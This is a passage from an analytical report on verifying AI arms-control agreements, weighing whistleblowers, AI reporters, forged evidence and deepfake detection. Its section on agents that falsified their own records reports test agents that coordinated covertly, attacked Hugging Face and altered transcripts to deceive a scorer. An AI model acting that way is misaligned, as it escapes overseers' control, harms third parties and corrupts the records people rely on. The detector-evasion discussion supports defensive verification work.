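If nobody reports a breach, that is some evidence of compliance, and it is stronger evidence when more people would know about a breach and when they are freer to speak. Suppose that each person involved in a secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 95% with 300 people, 63% with 100, and 18% with 20.

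Coercion lowers these figures and makes the witnesses less independent. If State B threatens the families of the whole team, 300 people may stay silent for the same reason, and the arbiter can learn little more from their silence than from one person's.

Private interviews can produce evidence that a voluntary programme misses, because people may accidentally reveal a violation when their stories don't match. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors could make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them because of the potential for government abuse. A state could use the same detectors to find out which of its staff had spoken to the inspectors.

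### AI systems that report violations

As AI systems take over engineering work, fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A host could remove this behaviour or never put it in, but that would require people, any of whom might become a whistleblower.

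A host can't threaten an AI system's family, and a promise of money probably wouldn't tempt it to lie. The reward rule therefore does little to make its reports more reliable. Their reliability depends mostly on who trained the system and what information it received. If State A's agents placed false training logs where AI systems doing State B's engineering work would read them, those systems might report a breach that never happened. A thousand copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake, so an arbiter should count their reports as one source.

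Even rare errors could overwhelm the investigators. If 10,000 AI agents each made one mistaken report every 1,000 days, investigators would receive ten false reports a day. The host would also worry that the agents might leak other information through the channel. A form with a few fixed answers would limit what could leak, though it would limit what investigators could learn.

A lack of reports from these systems would be reassuring only if the monitor could confirm that the host was running the versions trained to report. Checking this would require the signed logs, network taps or repeated computations described earlier, and a secret cluster would have none of them. A report from an AI system is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate, like an alarm from Kimpson's current probe.

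## What false evidence has done in past arms-control disputes

Treating a report as a reason to investigate protects an innocent host only if states wait for the investigation and accept its result. Governments have not always done so. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States relied on forged papers about uranium from Niger and on an Iraqi engineer who had made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin weapon, but the best-known samples of the alleged weapon were probably bee droppings. In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories, a charge that no independent body has confirmed.

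In the Iraqi case, false evidence helped a government argue for war. The two main American inquiries didn't try to determine whether the war would have happened without it. They investigated how the intelligence services had gone wrong, and their reports are unusually detailed about who checked what, and when.

### The Niger papers

In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's, told the CIA that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report in February 2002 included the purported text of an agreement for 500 tons of yellowcake a year. Yellowcake is a uranium concentrate that needs further processing before use in a reactor or bomb.

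The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how analysts disagreed about the story. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted it from the start, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and Iraq would very likely get caught. Analysts at the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency were more impressed by the detail in the second report.

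The early checks settled little. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson that he knew of no uranium sale to Iraq, but that he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and thought it wanted to discuss uranium. Most analysts thought this account supported the story, but State Department analysts thought it supported their doubts.

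In November 2002 the US Navy reported that uranium bound for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin, and gave the phone number of a businessman willing to talk. Nobody contacted him. An American officer examined the suspected storage site in December and saw what looked like bales of cotton, but used no radiation detector. The officer's findings did not appear in a report until February 2003.

The papers themselves reached the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. An Italian journalist brought copies from a source who wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. A State Department analyst soon noticed a "funky" stamp on them. The same stamp was on a companion document describing a military campaign that supposedly united Iraq and Iran, an idea he thought completely implausible. His bureau offered copies to other agencies on 16 October, the day President Bush signed a congressional resolution authorising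 force against Iraq. Someone at the CIA apparently took a set and filed it in a vault. The CIA's Iraq analysts didn't get copies until January.

The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* dates the IAEA's request for the evidence to December 2002, while the Senate committee dates it to 6 January 2003. The United States handed over the papers on 4 February and said it could not confirm the reports. The agency compared the papers with genuine correspondence and questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger. Iraq said that an official's trip to several African countries in February 1999 might have started the rumour.

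On 3 March 2003 the IAEA told American diplomats that the papers were forgeries. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, written for President Bush in 2005, lists faults including misspelled words, forged signatures and wrong official titles. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the papers were "not authentic" and the specific allegations were unfounded.

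The inspectors needed 27 days, which is shorter than the seven-week training run in State A's accusation. But the United States had held the papers for almost four months before passing them on. An AI agreement could avoid much of that delay by requiring accusers to give their documents to the inspectorate on the day they make the accusation.

The forgery also made it seem that two intelligence services had independently reached the same conclusion. In November 2002 a French official told the United States that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. On 4 March 2003 the United States learned that the French assessment relied on the same forged papers. The CIA also concluded that its original reports, which came from another foreign intelligence service, were based on the forgery. An arbiter who treated the two services as independent sources would therefore have counted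 the same evidence twice.

Exposing the papers as forgeries did not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium. Some British officials still said they had separate, reliable intelligence, but Britain didn't disclose it. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that it had tried to buy uranium abroad. The Senate committee left the forger's identity and motive to an FBI investigation.

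### Curveball

The source code-named Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum. From January 2000, a German intelligence service passed his claims to the Pentagon's human intelligence service. By September 2001, the Pentagon service had sent out almost 100 reports based on them. He said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants, that one of these had started production as early as 1997, and that he had been present at an accident that killed several co-workers.

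Each organisation that handled the reports left an important part of the checking to someone else. The German service wouldn't let Americans question the source, saying that he refused to speak to them and knew no English. The Pentagon service considered itself a "conduit" and expected analysts to judge the information. Analysts found the source's story technically plausible but couldn't establish whether he had really had access to what he described.

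An American official met Curveball once, in May 2000, to check him for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a terrible hangover.

More warnings came in early 2001, when the German service described him as "out of control" and couldn't locate him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile trailers supposedly took. Analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq had built a temporary wall to fool the satellites. Similar reasoning could have explained away almost any image that contradicted him.

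Three other people each gave one report that seemed to confirm the story. One recanted in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Pentagon service declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and by July analysts were using it again. When Secretary of State Colin Powell made the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, he relied on both this man and Curveball. Nobody had told Powell about the fabrication notice or the doubts about Curveball.

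An intelligence officer said he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, by phone before the speech. According to the officer's account in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, Tenet answered with words like "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet told the commission he did not recall the warning.

The invasion didn't immediately expose Curveball. When American forces found two suspicious trailers in 2003, he pointed to parts in photographs that he said resembled those in the mobile plants he had described. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the American search for weapons, later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. The CIA formally withdrew his reporting as fabricated in May 2004, more than four years after his first report. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

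### Which evidence counted most

The most damaging evidence about Iraq's nuclear programme was genuine, because Iraq had tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy objected a day after the CIA's first assessment in April 2001, and by May it had found a conventional use for them. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts who favoured the centrifuge theory called the rockets a cover story.

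ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that Iraq's aluminium tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed that rockets were the best explanation. The WMD Commission blamed the mistaken US assessment of Iraq's nuclear programme chiefly on the misreading of the tubes. The error was honest in that nobody had faked the evidence, but the commission thought better analysis would have avoided it.

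The intelligence agencies themselves gave the Niger reports much less weight. In October 2002 they combined their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, which mentioned uranium from Africa in its main text but left it out of the key judgments. The official in charge told the Senate committee that he had kept the uranium claim in for completeness: "Nobody can say we didn't connect the dots." A layout change put the State Department's dissent about 60 pages away from the claim.

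Even so, the reports influenced the Department of Energy. It correctly rejected the tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of the alleged uranium purchases.

In October 2002 the CIA persuaded the White House to remove a claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa from a presidential speech, arguing that the evidence was weak and that Iraq already had a large stock of uranium. President Bush still included the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, attributing it to the British government. The intelligence agencies didn't ask the White House to remove it this time, and CIA director George Tenet later testified that he had never read the speech.

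Curveball had more influence on the judgment about biological weapons. U.S. intelligence agencies had earlier said that Iraq could have such weapons, but in the October 2002 estimate they said with "high confidence" that Iraq had them. The commission called heavy reliance on Curveball the primary reason for that mistake.

Analysts also believed the false evidence because they already expected to find weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and analysts did not want to miss another hidden programme. The commission concluded that they had in effect reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors had found no stockpiles before the invasion but could not account for some of Iraq's older chemical and biological weapons, so there was still some reason for suspicion.

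Sources disagree about how much politics shaped the assessments. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed them, but the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to a passage deep in the same report describing how two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability.

A 2008 Senate report compared officials' speeches with the intelligence they had. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, it found that the claims about Iraq's weapons were largely consistent with that intelligence, unlike the claims about Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* notes that the report also found several specific weapons claims that the intelligence didn't support.

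The CIA's public paper on Iraqi weapons supposedly summarised the October 2002 estimate, but Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, identified a draft from July, before Congress had asked for the estimate. The early draft suggests that officials used some of the evidence to explain a policy to the public as well as to form one, though it doesn't prove that leaders had already chosen war.

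### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill and sometimes killed them. On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in West Berlin that physical evidence from Southeast Asia contained abnormal levels of mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. The evidence was a sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins to its allies. Using such a weapon would have violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and possessing it would have violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

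Both sources of the evidence had an interest in the accusation. The refugees had fled the forces they were accusing and had reason to want foreign help. The Reagan administration distrusted Soviet promises and wanted Congress to fund new chemical weapons. These interests do not show that anyone lied, and American officials seem to have believed the accusation.

Government scientists soon noticed that the yellow spots contained a lot of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, a bee expert, proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which digest the inside of pollen grains and excrete the shells. In Thailand in 1984, they saw swarms of bees produce showers of yellow droppings. They and three colleagues published the argument in *Scientific American* in 1985. British and US Army laboratories also tested many more samples and failed to confirm the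 original toxin findings.

Before Haig spoke, the UN had appointed experts to investigate reports of chemical attacks, but they couldn't visit the alleged sites in Laos and Cambodia. In their final report in December 1982, the experts said that the allegations remained unproven but that they could not disregard the circumstantial evidence.

The bee explanation accounts well for the yellow spots, but less well for the illnesses and deaths that refugees described. Some researchers still think that attacks with some chemical took place, and the United States has never withdrawn its accusation. The toxin finding was probably an error, but nobody has fully resolved the wider dispute.

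The United States did not retaliate militarily, but the administration cited yellow rain in its campaign for new chemical weapons. Congress approved the weapons in 1985, and production began in 1987. The large Soviet chemical arsenal was a reason to build them even without the yellow rain allegation. Negotiations for a ban on chemical weapons continued throughout the dispute and produced a treaty that opened for signature in 1993.

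The Soviet Union was secretly running a huge biological weapons programme when the United States made its doubtful accusation about "yellow rain", which scientists later attributed to bee droppings. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected the real cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. An arbiter who dismissed everything Washington said after the bee findings would have rejected its correct accusation about Sverdlovsk too.

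### Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, within two weeks of launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it had found evidence that the United States was funding biological weapons work there. The accusation drew on a real program, in which the United States had openly spent about $200 million since 2005 on Ukrainian laboratories and health facilities. The United States said the money was for disease surveillance and the safe storage of dangerous microbes.

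Russia also published orders to destroy samples as the invasion began, and presented them as evidence of a cover-up. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous pathogens so that fighting would not release them. An innocent laboratory in a war zone might well destroy its samples, although a guilty one would have done the same.

A finding of breach would have helped Russia justify a war already under way, and Ukraine and the United States had an equally obvious interest in denying the charge. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could have visited the laboratories. In March the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

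The treaty instead offers two procedures, and Russia used both. It first asked for a formal consultative meeting of the treaty's members, who met in Geneva that September, heard both sides and reached no consensus. In October Russia submitted a complaint to the Security Council, the first time any state had done so under the treaty. Russia proposed that a commission of the Council's 15 members, including itself and the United States, investigate.

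On 2 November 2022 the Council rejected the proposal. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the three permanent members' vetoes. Russia had persuaded very few of the Council's members. But a decision not to investigate doesn't establish what happened in a laboratory, and Russia went on repeating the charge.

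### When states waited and when they did not

The table compares the four cases. For the first two, "how long" means the time it took to show that the evidence was false.

| | Niger papers | Curveball | Yellow rain | Laboratories in Ukraine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What was wrong? | Forgery | Invention by a source | Probably honest error, with parts still disputed | Disputed claim with no independent confirmation |
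| Who supplied it? | A foreign intelligence service and, later, a journalist's source | An Iraqi asylum seeker, through a foreign service | Refugees and the US government | The Russian government |
| What was their interest? | The journalist's source wanted money; the forger's motive is unclear | Asylum and the fall of Saddam Hussein | Foreign help for the refugees; support for new weapons in Washington | Justification for an invasion |
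| What checks were available? | Comparison with genuine papers and questions to both governments | Checks on his background, interviews and satellite images | Laboratory tests, fieldwork and interviews | Consultations and a Security Council complaint, but no standing inspectorate |
| Who made them? | The IAEA, after doubts at the State Department | Mainly the CIA and the Iraq Survey Group | University and government scientists, and UN experts | Treaty members and the Security Council, without visiting the sites |
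| How long did they take? | 27 days with the papers, but over 16 months from the first report | Over four years | Two to five years for the main scientific work | About eight months, with no finding on the facts |
| What did states do meanwhile? | The US prepared for war and invaded 12 days after the public exposure | The US invaded Iraq | The US funded new chemical weapons, and treaty talks continued | Russia continued its war, and the Council refused an investigation |

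The Niger case is the clearest example of a check that worked but did not stop action. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), dated 11 March, said the CIA did not dispute the IAEA's conclusion about the papers. On 16 March, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that the IAEA was wrong to find no evidence of an active nuclear weapons programme. The US government advised the inspectors to leave Baghdad that night, according to a statement by ElBaradei that the United Nations released, and the invasion began on 19 March.

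Part of the explanation is that the accusation did not depend on the papers alone, and an accuser with many weak pieces of evidence can give up any one of them and keep the conclusion. A Pentagon memo of 8 March argued that the IAEA was dismissing the uranium purchases largely because of a single set of documents. It pointed to other intelligence, including the warehouse in Benin, where the American officer had already seen only cotton, and a fax found on a Somali businessman that did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger.

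An AI agreement could make this harder by requiring State A to say in advance which conclusion each item supports and whether any items share a source. If State B then showed that the chip log was forged, the arbiter could see how much of the case was left. State A would also have to tell every recipient when it withdrew an item. The Pentagon's failure to recall the exile group's report shows why a warning filed separately isn't enough.

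False alarms were easier to manage in other disputes. Ifft recalls that during the Cold War some people mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. Governments sometimes felt the resulting furore forced them to make public statements before anyone had analysed the data, but the two superpowers could also discuss such suspicions in private commissions, which Ifft considers generally effective.

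Differences in military power may explain these outcomes better than the quality of institutional checks does. The United States could invade Iraq at a risk its leaders considered acceptable, whereas attacking the Soviet Union over yellow rain would have risked nuclear war. The Security Council denied Russia an endorsement over Ukraine, but it could not stop a war that a permanent member had already begun. States with good evidence also sometimes act without waiting for institutions to check it, as Israel did when it struck Syria in 2007.

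False evidence can strengthen a case for force, especially when it matches what officials already believe and the accused is much weaker than the accuser, but none of these four cases shows that it was enough on its own to start a war between states that would otherwise have stayed at peace. Two nuclear powers in a dispute over AI would have strong reasons for caution, but either might also believe that waiting several months would let the other finish its model.

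### The fabrications that nobody found

All of this evidence comes from accusations that were discredited or at least disputed. If nobody detected a forgery, historians would probably list it as a proven breach, so nobody can work out how often fabrications succeed from the ones that failed.

The false evidence about Iraq was exposed under unusually favourable conditions. The Niger forger got dates and titles wrong, and the IAEA had genuine correspondence to compare with the forgeries. Investigators could test Curveball's story thoroughly because the United States had occupied Iraq and could search it. Few accused states are searched that thoroughly. Even years of inspection may not settle whether a document is genuine, as with the disputed papers on Iran's nuclear work.

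This gap in the record could bias conclusions in either direction. Suppose states have faced 100 fabrications, of which 10 led to escalation. Because wars attract inquiries, investigators expose eight of those 10 but only nine of the 90 that had little effect. Escalation would then have followed 47% of the 17 known fabrications, compared with 10% of all 100.

Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 fabrications led to escalation because they were skilful enough to convince people, and that investigators exposed only four of those 40 for the same reason. If investigators also exposed 30 of the 60 that had little effect, only four of the 34 known fabrications, or about 12%, would have led to escalation, compared with 40% of all fabrications.

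Nobody knows which of these invented examples is closer to reality. Whether false evidence is exposed also depends on who still has the means and motive to investigate it. The State Department's analyst distrusted the Niger papers within days of receiving them, but no one discredited them publicly until an agency outside the American government did.

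## Whether AI makes evidence easier to forge or plant

One of the forged Niger papers gave the wrong day of the week for a meeting, a mistake that a current language model could catch in seconds. Past forgers worked without such help, so fabrications today may be more convincing than the historical record suggests. It is less clear that they have become harder to expose. The IAEA exposed the Niger forgeries by checking them against outside sources, which the forger couldn't have controlled even with better software. How much AI helps depends on whether someone is inventing an image or document, altering a digital record, or carrying out real activity on another party's machines.

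### Pictures, recordings and documents

Generative models can produce a photograph of an event that never happened, imitate a particular person's voice, or write a memo in the style of a ministry. State A could use them to fake a picture of chips in State B's warehouse or a recording of a phone call in which an official orders the run.

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which manages the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a warning about fake images. An inspection settled the matter easily because the bridge was still there to look at, but a training run that ended last month is no longer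 there to inspect.

The same study tested 32 intelligence analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. Each judged 40 pictures of people, some real and some AI-generated, with no time limit, and on average they were right 72% of the time. They then had 30 minutes of training on typical flaws, such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, and judged another 40 pictures. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, though with so few analysts the true gain could be between about 3 and 15 points. Most of the improvement came from recognising real photographs as real. The fakes came from image generators that are now at least two years old, so analysts may do worse on pictures from newer ones.

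People who only glance at a picture do much worse. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged a deliberately difficult set of pictures online. They spent about seven seconds on each and got 54% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Detection software also has an uneven record. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a widely used test, consists of material that circulated on social media in 2024. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that three open-source detectors classified between 61% and 69% of its images correctly, and the best commercial one 82%. When the researchers retuned a simple older detector, it reached 81%, so some of the poor results reflect careless setup. Even so, *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the commercial products scored well below what their makers advertise.

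Detectors learn the traces that particular generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones. Detectors that do well on older collections of fake videos often fail on videos from unfamiliar generators. *DF26* (2026) responds to this problem with a new collection of fake videos of people speaking in public. Ordinary compression and resizing can also erase the traces. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition on damaged images, warns that a forger may damage an image on purpose to defeat detectors.

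Even a perfect detector would miss some deceptions. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) gives the example of an authentic image with a deceptive caption. State A could take a genuine photograph of a data centre in a third country and say it shows State B's warehouse.

Software has less to examine in a typed document than in a photograph, so investigators mostly have to check its contents against other records. AI can help a forger avoid errors of form, but it can't reveal where an official was on a given afternoon unless someone has stolen the official's diary. AI may matter more because it increases the number of forgeries. The inspectors needed 27 days to expose the Niger papers. If a state sent them 20 equally demanding sets of false documents and they checked one set at a time, they would need about 18 months.

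### Forged satellite images

Satellite images matter more to an AI agreement than portraits do, and until recently researchers had few good fake ones for testing detectors. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, found blurring, warped shapes and website logos in existing collections of fakes. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, they made 30 better fakes by hand, too few to learn much about how well detectors work.

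A larger test followed in November 2026. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, collected 18,410 satellite and aerial images from six sources of real pictures and eight recent image generators, along with pictures they had partly altered. They trained five detectors on some of the images and tested them under three conditions. In the easiest, the real and fake images came from the same sources as the training images. In the second, the fakes came from new generators, and in the third, the real images also came from new sources.

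| Detector | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new generators | Accuracy, new generators and new real sources | Real images called fake (third condition) | Fakes missed (third condition) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% | 21% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% | 17% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% | 28% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% | 22% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% | 28% |

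The third condition is the most relevant to an accusation. Cameras and image processing differ between satellites, and a detector can mistake genuine pictures from an unfamiliar camera for forgeries. If State A's evidence comes from a secret satellite, no outside detector will have been trained on that satellite's genuine pictures.

Suppose an arbiter receives 1,000 such images and 100 of them are forgeries. At the error rates in the table, Co-Spy would flag 83 of the forgeries and 414 genuine images, so only one in six flagged images would be fake. DINOv3-sup would flag 72 forgeries and 63 genuine images. Slightly more than half of its flagged images would be fake, but it would miss 28 forgeries.

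Finding the altered part of a real picture was also difficult. A program called TruFor scored 0.95 out of 1 on the older collection that it had trained on and 0.27 on the new one. Training it on the new collection raised the second score to 0.80. None of these tests used thermal images like the one in State A's accusation, so detectors could do better or worse on thermal images.

An arbiter can check a satellite picture by asking another satellite operator for images of the same place, as the IAEA did when Iran disputed the pictures of Parchin. This works well for a building but badly for heat, because there is nothing left to photograph once the chips are idle. An inspectorate could reduce the problem by routinely buying images of large industrial sites from several companies before anybody makes an accusation. A forger would then have to make a fake consistent with the pictures already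 in the archive.

### Malware that seemed to come from North Korea

A real attack can also contain false clues. In February 2018 a program known as Olympic Destroyer wiped computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, researchers had within days found features they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea. Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, explained that such resemblances are weak evidence because hackers reuse each other's code, and some copy it deliberately to mislead investigators.

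The most persuasive clue pointed to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain a hidden list of the tools used. The list in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware. SecurityWeek reported that it matched nothing else in the database of Kaspersky, a Russian security company.

Kaspersky exposed the deception by comparing the list with the program it supposedly described. According to Securelist, its research blog, the list named programming tools from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist then and began with code that only the 2010 version of the tools produces. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different list. Somebody had evidently copied the list from Lazarus. The researchers also found another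 version of the malware, apparently built soon after the attack, with a list that looked genuine. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to fake it.

Kaspersky says it suspected a false flag from the start because the match seemed too good to be true, though that is an easy claim to make in hindsight. Anyone with the file can repeat the comparison, so it doesn't depend on trusting Kaspersky. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, but none has stood trial.

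An AI system could now help a forger look for this kind of inconsistency before releasing the malware, and could help investigators look for it too. The forger's task is probably harder, because one copy with the wrong details can expose the deception and the forger can't take back copies that others have collected.

### Agents that falsified their own records

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that would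 score them.

The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the transcripts of their work, so some learned to falsify them. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, the agent had at some point made the record show a different command from the one it ran. METR saw agents try this only in small and obvious ways. Where agents discussed their reasons, they wrote of deceiving the scorer and did not mention deceiving people. METR found no case of an agent successfully changing its transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out.

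Signing the logs might not have helped, because the agents interfered before the system wrote each entry. Having several sets of records did help. METR took 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. One set of logs could not have shown how much was missing from it. Hugging Face had meanwhile reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside machine they had used, according to its own timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

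The two companies' records also supported each other. OpenAI's technical report says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after noticing the theft, and its investigators had come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The victim and the company responsible had opposed interests and had begun investigating separately.

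METR's findings also have weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it acknowledged worrying that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

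### An AI operation that nobody ordered

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it did not know which model was behind the attack and had reported the incident to the police. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until four days later. If the victim had been a government computing centre in State A and the agents had belonged to a laboratory in State B, State A would have had proof of a real attack while State B sincerely denied any part in it.

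The evidence would also have looked like the work of a spy agency, because hundreds of agents had divided the tasks among themselves, used other people's accounts and machines, and experimented with falsifying records. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a test of this kind but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for such incidents did not understand the activity's significance at the time. An accuser would quote the staff's advice as proof that the company knew.

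OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended, and the transcripts support this claim, since the agents repeatedly wrote that they were trying to cheat on a test. But those transcripts were on OpenAI's computers. To be believed, a state in the same position would have to let outsiders read its laboratory's internal records, and it might prefer looking guilty to giving them access.

A guilty state could also blame its agents for something it had ordered. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would let it offer that excuse quickly. An agreement could avoid the question of intent by holding each host responsible for every large run on its chips, whoever started it. It could also reduce the penalty if the host reports the run promptly. These rules would give hosts a reason to watch their agents. The agreement would need an exception for runs that outsiders start. Otherwise, State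 A could have its front company plant a run on State B's chips and then demand the penalty.

The excuse is less plausible for a long training run than for a break-in. The attack on Hugging Face lasted a few days, but a seven-week run on thousands of chips would delay other work, and the people waiting would probably ask who was using the chips.

### What a signed photograph can show

Camera makers and software companies have developed a standard, known publicly as Content Credentials, for attaching a signed history to a picture or recording. A camera that supports the standard signs the picture along with details such as the time and the camera model, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change.

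A photograph's signed history authenticates the picture but doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen. The device can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that had no valid history.

A missing history proves very little, because most genuine pictures don't have one and many websites remove it when someone uploads a picture. The engineer in State A's case would have a good reason to delete it herself, since it might help State B identify her phone. Insisting on signed pictures would therefore exclude evidence like hers, just as insisting on signed chip logs would.

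Signatures could be more useful for images from commercial satellites than for those from a state's own. If several companies signed every image as it arrived and gave copies to an inspectorate, no government could later alter one unnoticed. A signature from State A's own satellite would show only that State A vouches for the image, which the arbiter would already know.

### Dismissing true evidence as fake

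States dismissed genuine evidence as false long before AI, as Russia did when it denied that its 9M729 missile existed. Better fakes make such denials easier to believe, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend."

The best-known experiments on dismissing real evidence as fake are in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). The researchers told more than 15,000 American adults about real political scandals and varied how the politician responded. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who did not respond. The tactic worked when people had read about the scandal but had little effect when they had watched a video of it. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before AI made convincing videos easy to produce, so video may now be less effective against false denials.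 They also measured voters' support for politicians, and a government deciding on sanctions would presumably examine the evidence more carefully.

Warning people about fakes can make them doubt real pictures. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training made people nearly 20 percentage points better at recognising fake faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. Their own training of intelligence analysts did not have this effect, so the content of the training evidently matters.

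A guilty host could also use detection software to discredit genuine evidence. In the hardest of the Oak Ridge tests, the five detectors wrongly called between 7% and 46% of real images fake. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of the five would reject a given genuine image would be 78%. The true figure is probably lower, because similar programs tend to make similar mistakes. Still, State B could run a genuine image through all five and publish only a result that called it fake. State A could likewise publish only a favorable result for a forgery.

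An agreement could prevent this by naming the detectors in advance and requiring every result to go to the arbiter. It could also require a host that alleges forgery to say which part of the evidence is false and to produce records that bear on it. For example, if State B claimed the thermal image was fake, it would have to hand over the building's electricity records for that week. State B could forge those too, but they would have to match the power company's records and any satellite pictures already in the inspectorate's archive.

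## How strong the evidence must be before a state acts

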